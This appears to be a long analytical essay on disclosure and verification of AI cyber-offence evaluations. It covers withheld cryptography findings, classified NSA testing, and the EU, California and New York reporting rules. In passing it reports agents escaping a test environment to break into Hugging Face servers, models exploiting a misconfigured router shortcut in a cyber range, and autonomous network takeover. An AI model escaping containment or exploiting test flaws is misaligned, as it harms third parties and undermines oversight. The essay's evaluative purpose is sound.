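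The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and that they had promptly reported them to the government. They added that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. They did not name the models or the affected cryptography, or say how much weaker the cryptography had become. They also declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

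Anthropic had behaved quite differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. One greatly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other was an improved attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The December case also involved Anthropic's cryptography research, but people's data depended on the cryptography being studied. Deciding what to publish on that basis seems right, and better than treating all results about cryptography as sensitive.

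Withholding the finding was easier because defenders could act without it. Whichever methods are weak, the remedy is to move to the new standards. But without the finding, an organization can't tell which of its systems to move first. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA, in guidance for the most sensitive government networks, told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. This gave those operators a place to start, but readers could only guess whether the list was related to the discoveries.

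The main drawback of the partial disclosure was that it left people to guess. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt rumors that laboratories were withholding encryption breakthroughs. A week later, two of the laboratories confirmed that they had unpublished findings. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), and experts had to explain that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

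The most useful reassurance came from a leak. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, the standard that protects websites, online banking and email, was not compromised, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The companies could have announced this themselves. Ruling out a standard does narrow a rival's search, just as naming one program in twenty does, but they had already ruled out the post-quantum standards, and a false rumor that RSA had been broken was causing harm.

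The joint statement gives almost no information about what the models can do. It omits the budget, the number of attempts and the share of the work that people did. Publishing these details would be harmless for an ordinary hacking test, but it might not be here. Trying to break major cryptography is expensive, and a rival laboratory would want to know how much the attempt cost and how long it took before deciding whether to try. This is probably the best argument for withholding the dates of discovery, and it applies to few other tests.

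### Withholding a result or stopping the research

The US government apparently wanted to limit the research itself, as well as the release of results. According to Faisal's summary, the New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, added that Google had also paused. It also reported that the NSA was considering whether people in the AI industry should need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and whether the agency should see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

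On December 8 the NSA answered that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. The denial is hard to reconcile with the reported pauses, unless the NSA does not count a halt in one field as slowing technology down.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports close coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that they can only keep trusting it if the attempts continue. She adds that no one can assume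 mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

She does not address the risk that an unpublished discovery could be stolen, which would not arise if nobody had made it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China might take the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Careful disclosure does not help if the laboratories can't protect such findings, because adversaries will have them anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the government's claim to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

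How long secrecy can last therefore matters. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If so, a rival could repeat a discovery made in early October by early January, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved all their systems. The figure is rough, and a general 90-day lag does not imply the same lag on a particular problem. Still, it suggests that withholding the methods gains useful time, while a long halt would use up that time without telling defenders what else is weak. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected, in comments to Reuters cited by Geo News, that no government can keep a monopoly over mathematics.

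Requiring clearances could bar the people best able to check a result from doing so. According to one source, some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

### Classification under Executive Order 14409

Classification is the strongest response to an information hazard. Only people with a clearance and a need for the information may see a classified result, and anyone who passes it on may face prosecution. The US government has chosen classification for its own tests of AI hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a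 "covered frontier model".

Taking part is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They then help the government choose those partners, which get early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in its section on this arrangement authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

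Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The public therefore doesn't know the tasks or the threshold, and the order does not require anyone to announce which models are covered. Even if a developer announced that its model was not covered, readers could not tell how far below the threshold it fell.

In October, Mingyan Liu criticized this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, and that no outsider has both the position and the expertise to catch a mistake. This slightly oversimplifies the order, which has several departments develop the benchmark together, but the NSA takes part in both tasks and makes the final decision. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing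 trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company was rightly included or left out.

She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers do research for the government under long-term agreements and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

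This would be a clear and fairly cheap improvement, but the assessors would be less independent than they sound. Liu counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help with speed, but a center that relies on the Pentagon for its income may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, that its threshold is wrong. The assessors' findings would also be secret, so the proposal would make errors less likely but wouldn't make any result comparable with a public one.

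The case for secrecy is nevertheless serious. A classified test can include real unpatched flaws and knowledge of how foreign states attack, which no public benchmark could. Its tasks stay out of training data. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tune a model to score just below it. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the strongest models in tests and to deal with an encryption crisis. For a narrow set of tests, these are better reasons for secrecy than most private benchmarks have.

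They don't justify keeping the whole process secret. In December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government handled the encryption findings sensibly. His account gives no names or numbers, so it is difficult to check. If it is right, an officially voluntary process has in practice stopped models, based on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Publishing the number of models the government assessed, judged to be covered and delayed would not help attackers.

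A developer with a classified result can't cite the evidence, but where the rules allow, it can state which checkpoint the government tested, when, and whether the result changed the release. It should also run an unclassified test of the same ability, because a statement such as "government experts have assessed the model" is not a substitute for one.

### Secret tasks with public scores

AISI, Irregular and OpenAI also use private tasks. Several methods let testers keep tasks secret and still publish scores that outsiders can interpret.

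With a held-back set, testers write one large pool of tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest. Because chance decided which task went where, the two halves should be about equally hard. Say M-2 solves 34 of 40 public tasks and 24 of 40 hidden ones, or 85 and 60 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 40 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.096

so the gap of 25 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 44 points. That is too large to put down to chance, and the likeliest reason is that M-2 had met some of the public tasks or their solutions in training. The 60 percent is the better estimate of its ability. Outsiders can study the public half to see what kind of task the hidden half contains, which they can't do when everything is secret.

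A hidden task set becomes less useful the more it is used. When testers run a closed model on the developer's servers, those servers receive every task. The testers must either get the developer to agree not to store the tasks or train on them, or run the model on machines the testers control. A developer that can submit unlimited versions can also pick the one that happened to score best, even if it never sees a task. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and returning only a total score.

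Replacing the tasks regularly keeps the test from wearing out but makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. One remedy is to carry over some tasks, such as 10 of the 40, and use them to put both rounds on one scale, as CAISI does with different benchmarks. Those 10 tasks then have to stay secret the longest, and with so few of them the comparison is imprecise. The testers can publish the retired tasks so that the public can judge whether the old test was a good one.

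A tester can use a hash to show that it did not alter the tasks after seeing the results. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The tester publishes the hash of the task files before testing and the files themselves after retiring them, so anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that the tasks stayed the same, but not that the tester scored them correctly.

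When a developer claims one spectacular success instead of a success rate, outsiders can sometimes verify it directly. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a commentary on the cryptographic attacks that Anthropic published in July, points out that the attack on HAWK was very easy to check because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The researchers could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered keys. The faster attack on AES was harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps in such cases, but experts still have to check that it proves the relevant statement.

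A verifier can check a secret attack without seeing the code. If the attack breaks public-key cryptography, the verifier could create a new key pair, give the developer only the public key, and wait for the developer to return the private key. If it exploits a software flaw, the verifier could put a random word in a protected file on a fresh copy of the program and ask the developer's agent to read it. Success would be strong evidence that the attack works. The verifier would learn nothing about how it works, provided that the developer ran the agent and the verifier kept no record of the traffic. These tests can't show how many attempts the attack took or how much a person helped.

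Only an outsider who reads the logs can verify rates and budgets. The verifier could be one of Liu's assessors, a government institute or a firm such as Irregular. It would confirm the number of tasks, the runs started and excluded, the token limit and the check for cheating, and would publish those facts under its own name while the tasks remained secret. The NSA could allow the same for its classified benchmark. For example, the verifier could report that a model solved 18 of 60 tasks in five attempts each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, and that an older public model solved 6 under the same conditions. Readers would learn a good deal about progress without seeing any of the tasks.

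## Why developers hold back results, and what the law requires

Security concerns can justify withholding an attack or a private set of tasks, but hardly a token limit or a margin of error. The STREAM graders found that developers leave out these harmless details too. Some of the developers' reasons are on record, while others are inferred from the companies' situation and deserve less weight.

### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

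In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ITPro, the company cited "legal uncertainties", and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Code covers much more than test results, so his statement doesn't explain why any particular score is missing.

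California's law may discourage developers from reporting detailed results, though this is an inference. The law forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each extra figure in a system card is another statement that could be wrong. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in a token count should be safe, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer one vague sentence to a table.

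Developers also say they must protect sensitive information. OpenAI gave this reason for dismissing three researchers in October 2026, in a dispute described below. Protecting trade secrets is a related reason, which legislators in California and New York have accepted by letting developers redact them. A scaffold may be a trade secret. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because a good scaffold can multiply a model's score and would be useful to a competitor. Trade secrecy could therefore explain why a developer withholds its prompts and code, but not why it omits the number of attempts.

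Cost and release deadlines are also inferred reasons for holding back results. The EU Code evidently makes allowance for them, because it lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one at once. But it costs a developer very little to report settings that the testing software has already logged.

Critics often suspect developers of hiding unflattering comparisons, but on hacking tests both low and high scores can be unwelcome. A low score makes the product look weak, while a high one may oblige the company to add precautions or delay the release. Meta and Google have both published scores of 0 percent on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular. Those scores don't help market the models, but they are reassuring in a safety report. When a developer leaves a result out, readers can't tell whether it was low or high.

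Contracts with outside testers may also keep results private. The EU Code expects evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it, so such agreements are normal. Outsiders would have to read the contract to establish whether it has suppressed a particular result.

### What outsiders could not learn about Mythos Preview

When Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026, it had to work around many gaps of this kind. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI treated the two abilities separately and reached a firm conclusion only about the second.

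Epoch AI's index for exploiting flaws put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview also did much better on the newer benchmarks that neither model had saturated. Epoch AI called the advance in exploit development major, and the evidence supports that.

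Some people had argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 seemed just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that several of the early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Part of the public dispute was therefore about a single reporting field, the model version.

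To build the index, Epoch AI had to read some scores off published charts. It combined average success rates with pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16 scores. It asked Irregular privately whether different laboratories' results on CyScenarioBench were comparable, and Irregular said they were. The security company XBOW had published a chart from its own benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm further details. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, it relied on the creators' private estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of them allow the attack the test requires.

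Developers are not responsible for all of these gaps. Epoch AI had to leave the April version's successes on AISI's Cooling Tower range out of its index because AISI, a government institute, had not published the average number of steps, though it almost certainly had the figure. No other model had completed the range, so the index omits one of the clearest differences between Mythos Preview and its rivals.

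Epoch AI could not determine how large the advance in finding flaws was. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organizations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the program also included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and outsiders don't know how much the organizations spent on the search in either period.

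The May figure is 3.62 times the baseline. If spending had doubled, the number of flaws found per dollar would have risen 81 percent, which would suggest a better tool. If spending had risen fivefold, the number per dollar would have fallen 28 percent. The tool could still be better in that case, since the easy flaws are found first, but the count alone would not be evidence of it.

The partners' accounts differ. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program.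 The partners who praised Mythos Preview had received free credits.

A private Anthropic benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison. On it, Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5 percent. But outsiders can't run the benchmark, and its scores also depend on skill at exploitation. To compare the models fairly, outsiders would need to know how much code each one searched, how many tokens it used and how many of its findings people confirmed. They would also need results from an older model run on the same code with the same budget. Publishing these totals wouldn't help an attacker once the flaws were fixed.

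### The dispute over talking to METR

A developer's staff can fill some gaps by explaining things to an outside evaluator. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff may do this. OpenAI had hired the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. METR published a detailed report in late August.

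On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and did not describe the violations.

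Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had received no further details. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

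Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it meant. Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know which facts are safe to share will probably share fewer, and may withhold facts an evaluator needs, such as which checkpoint the evaluator received or whether a filter was really off.

### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission (2025) published the Code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

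Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have three qualities:

- internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of flaws in method;
- external validity, meaning that the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test;
- reproducibility, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other people can check them.

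A test on a cyber range without defenders can have excellent internal validity but poor external validity. For external validity, the Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For internal validity, it suggests large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and close reading of transcripts. The Code offers these only as examples of how a developer "may" demonstrate each quality. A developer can also demonstrate reproducibility by giving its data and code securely to the EU's AI Office, in which case others may be unable to repeat the test.

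The rule on elicitation is stricter, requiring signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own threat scenarios. For the separate purpose of protecting model weights, the Code describes a serious criminal group as about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million for one operation. If a developer used that description in its threat model, a tenth of that budget would pay for roughly 10,000 runs at the $10 or so that AISI paid for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens. A test with one attempt per task and a small token limit would clearly fall short. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' public disclosures with this rule, but readers can check only what the developers chose to disclose.

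The AI Office gets far more. A signatory's Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risk and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across model versions and settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss cheating. If 10 of 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, five random transcripts would include at least one of them only about 23 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so routinely for hacking tests.

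The developer must deliver this report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. Signatories must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk. The summary describes the results at a high level and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including those on cyber offence (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand documents and obtain access to a model for its own tests. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

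### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these summaries meets this requirement.

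SB 53, as enacted by the California Legislature, defines catastrophic risk narrowly for hacking. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help to a person for biological and similar weapons, but for cyberattacks it covers only what the model does itself without meaningful human oversight. A developer whose model made criminals much better hackers, but could not carry out an attack alone, would apparently have no duty under SB 53 to summarize that result. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds address this kind of help.

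New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature replaced the original text in 2026 with a version that closely resembles California's law. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, say that it requires much the same summaries and that a system card can also meet the requirement. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September. In November, the office opened registration for developers and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

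| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The AI Office, in full | The public, in summary; the state's Office of Emergency Services, for risks from internal use | The public, in summary; the oversight office, for risks from internal use |
| What the developer may redact | In the full report, only what national security law requires; in the public summary, also commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same as in California |
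| What the public sees | High-level results, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' part in them | Summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' part in them |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
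| Status in early December 2026 | AI Office enforcing the Act since August 2 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) is the source for the New York fines and also reports that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. California and New York exempt the reports on internal use from their public records laws. California's lawmakers first intended such assessments to be public. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, they later made the assessments confidential and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

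Suppose all three sets of rules applied to the invented model M-2, which succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts under common settings and 51 percent after tuning, where the cut-off was 50 percent. The AI Office would receive both figures and nearly everything else in the disclosure block. In California, the developer might publish one sentence saying that it had tested M-2's hacking ability and found the risk acceptable. The state's law doesn't define a summary or mention a token limit or a number of attempts. But the developer could hardly write that M-2 had stayed below the cut-off, because that would probably be a misleading statement.

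No federal law fills the gap. Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems by November 4, 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. Axios reported in July that leading laboratories were pushing back against the government's largely improvised testing.

The three laws differ, but developers need not write a separate report for each. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single standard that fits all three for reporting the risks of using a model inside the company, with the indicators about insider threats meant mainly for regulators. Cyber test results could be reported the same way, with one full report for the AI Office and a public version excerpted from it.

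### Compulsory fields

Both state laws require a developer that redacts something to describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the original for five years. The rule is weaker because it doesn't cover omissions. If a developer never included a token limit in its summary, it hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

A short list of compulsory fields would close this loophole. If the law required developers to report the model version, the state of the safeguards, the budget, the attempts per task and the number of successes, they would have to fill in each field or justify leaving it blank. Requiring the model version would have prevented much of the confusion over Mythos Preview's checkpoints. The list would not have revealed how much Anthropic's partners spent, because no reporting law covers those partners.

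New York may be able to add such fields without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists a section on rulemaking authority, though lawyers would need to determine whether that authority covers the contents of a system card. Developers could object, as Meta has, that regulators are asking for more than the law requires, but a fixed list leaves less legal uncertainty than the word "summary", and these five fields reveal no prompts or code.

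### Access for outside evaluators

The EU Code requires independent outside evaluations unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must get adequate time and computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. With that access, evaluators could check a developer's claim about elicitation by trying to get a higher score from the same model.

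California requires developers to disclose only how far outsiders were involved, so a developer can lawfully report that there was no outside involvement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. Those audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which is a weaker check than repeating a test.

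While the Code was being drafted, lobbyists argued that it should encourage outside assessment but not require it, because there are few qualified assessors and no agreement on what makes an external test valid. The shortage of assessors is real and is a good reason for the Code's exception, but the lack of agreement on validity applies just as much to developers' own tests. Release deadlines seem a weaker objection. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, which is longer than 20 business days, or four weeks.

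OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have been reluctant to let outside test results decide whether they release a model. At a New York City Council hearing in October, their representatives would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests, 張 reported.

### Publication by the tester

A developer can't leave out an awkward figure if somebody else writes the report. AISI published its own account of Mythos Preview, and CAISI does the same for the models it assesses. Outside reporting would most help readers who want to compare models from different companies, since one tester can use the same form for all of them. Outside reports can still be incomplete, as the missing Cooling Tower average shows.

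The Code gives evaluators stronger rights to publish after a model's release than before it. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to released models and may not retaliate against them for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving user data alone. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. For tests before release, evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings under the Code, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could therefore prevent publication with a confidentiality clause in the contract.

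Developers can fairly answer that evaluators see secrets when testing before a release that they wouldn't see afterwards. That justifies a right to check the draft for secrets within a fixed period, but not a veto over the results. Extending the 30-day limit to tests before release would give developers time for this check without giving them a veto.

### Terms for independence

Under the Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how much of its income a testing firm can earn from one developer and still count as independent. A firm that earns a tenth might qualify, and one that earns half probably would not. Firms such as Irregular need to know the threshold. Until one is set, whoever writes a report can state who paid for the test and whether the payment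 depended on the result.

The Code also bars developers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. This protects private tasks and stops a developer from watching a test and adjusting the model while the test is still running.

It offers less protection to the developer's own staff. It mentions, as one sign of a healthy company, not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks. A private evaluator such as METR is not an authority, so a conversation like Korbak's may fall outside this provision.

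A written agreement between developer and evaluator could cover such conversations. It would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and list what they may share without asking, such as checkpoints, safeguards, token limits and known faults in the test. It would also name who decides about everything else within a set time, such as two days. OpenAI says it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust", and such an agreement would support that trust as well as the researchers' aims. The company could report that an employee had shared something not on the list without revealing the information itself, and an employee who had shared only listed information could prove it.

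## Judging three published reports

Readers of a published report have to decide how much of its conclusion to believe. The proposals for standard reporting overlap considerably, and their main requirements amount to twelve questions that a reader can ask about almost any cyber report.

| Topic | Question | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who attacks what, and is the claim that the model has an ability or lacks one? | Frontier Model Forum |
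| Model version | Which checkpoint did the testers run, on whose servers and at what precision? | International network of institutes |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and how often did the model refuse? | STREAM |
| Scaffold | What tools did the model have, and did anyone adapt them to it? | NIST AI 800-2; international network |
| Budget | At what limit of tokens, time or money did a run stop? | AISI |
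| Attempts | How many runs did the testers start, finish and exclude? | STREAM |
| Task validity | Could a model succeed without the ability, or fail despite having it? | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
| Cheating checks | Who read the successful transcripts, and what did they find? | CAISI |
| Uncertainty | How wide is the interval, and does it cover only these tasks? | NIST AI 800-3 |
| Realism | Where did the model start, and who or what defended the target? | EU Code of Practice |
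| Withheld material | What did the author leave out on purpose, and why? | Frontier Model Forum; state laws |
| Verdict | What rule turned the score into a verdict, and who applied it? | STREAM |

An unsatisfactory answer weakens some conclusions more than others. Easy conditions, such as a target without defenders, raise scores. They cast doubt on a claim that the model could attack a real company, but they support a claim that it could not, since it failed even with that advantage. Tight conditions, such as a small token limit, lower scores and have the opposite effect on both claims. Many reports contain claims of both kinds, so readers have to check each condition against each claim.

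Three reports from the second half of 2026 pose different problems. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July, and AISI published its results on the Zero Energy range in December. The AI company Reflection described its own model, Beam, in a technical report. Because anyone can run and modify Beam's open weights, its column in the table lists what each answer has to show before it can support a claim about the limit of what people could do with the model.

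| Topic | Zero Energy | Kimi K3 | Beam: what the answer has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Two OpenAI models can take over a hardened network without human help | The model is well below the best closed models and above GLM-5.2 | That people with the weights could not go beyond a certain point |
| Model version | Pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Version released July 16; server and precision not given | That the testers ran the released weights without loss of precision |
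| Safeguards | Off | Left on, but they did not stop the attacks; off for the American models | How many failures were refusals |
| Scaffold | A machine with hacking tools; AISI expects a better scaffold to help | Not described | That somebody tuned it for hacking |
| Budget | Median use of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 million tokens per range run; not given for ExploitBench | That scores had stopped rising at the limit |
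| Attempts | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 finished runs; none for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 10 on the range; 0 complete exploits in 41 | Successes and attempts for each task |
| Task validity | No planted route, but an unplanned shortcut | Planted route in the range; public browser flaws | That the failed tasks were solvable with the same tools |
| Cheating checks | AISI reviews transcripts by hand as a rule | None described | That the successes were real |
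| Uncertainty | One network, so no interval for others | Intervals for ExploitBench and the overall score | That the limit holds for other tasks |
| Realism | Automated protection, no security team | No defenders or defensive tools | That a person could not get the model past the step where it failed |
| Withheld material | New techniques are the likeliest candidate | Reason why hosting restricted the tests | Which of the outside firm's results are missing |
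| Verdict | Supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating | A ranking, plus an ability to attack weakly defended networks | Who chose the wording |

### Zero Energy and its stated limits

Zero Energy simulates the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of computers and accounts, for corporate, management and research use. Their protections include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the machines. Each model started on a machine with hacking tools and network access but no login credentials. The testers gave it only a goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research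 domain's built-in administrator.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Because AISI disclosed the lost run, readers can exclude it or count it as a failure. The lower limit of the 95 percent interval for the success rate is 72 percent for 11 successes in 11 runs and 62 percent for 11 in 12, so excluding the run changes little.

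The setup error is more serious. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold, and can still claim that both models could take over this network from there. For an attacker who starts outside, the success rate is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network once inside. If the models got in half the time, 12 successes in 12 runs would become about 6. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

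It is plausible, though, that an attacker would start with a foothold. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A company that doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion could give the next attacker the same advantage.

The router trick was cheating by CAISI's definition, which covers any exploited gap in a test's design, but probably legitimate by AISI's, which concerns the task's scope and rules. Redescribing the test, as AISI did, seems better than throwing out the successes, because faking a network connection is real hacking. The key figure is how many of the 23 successful runs used the error, because any run that got in through the outward-facing machines supports the original, stronger claim.

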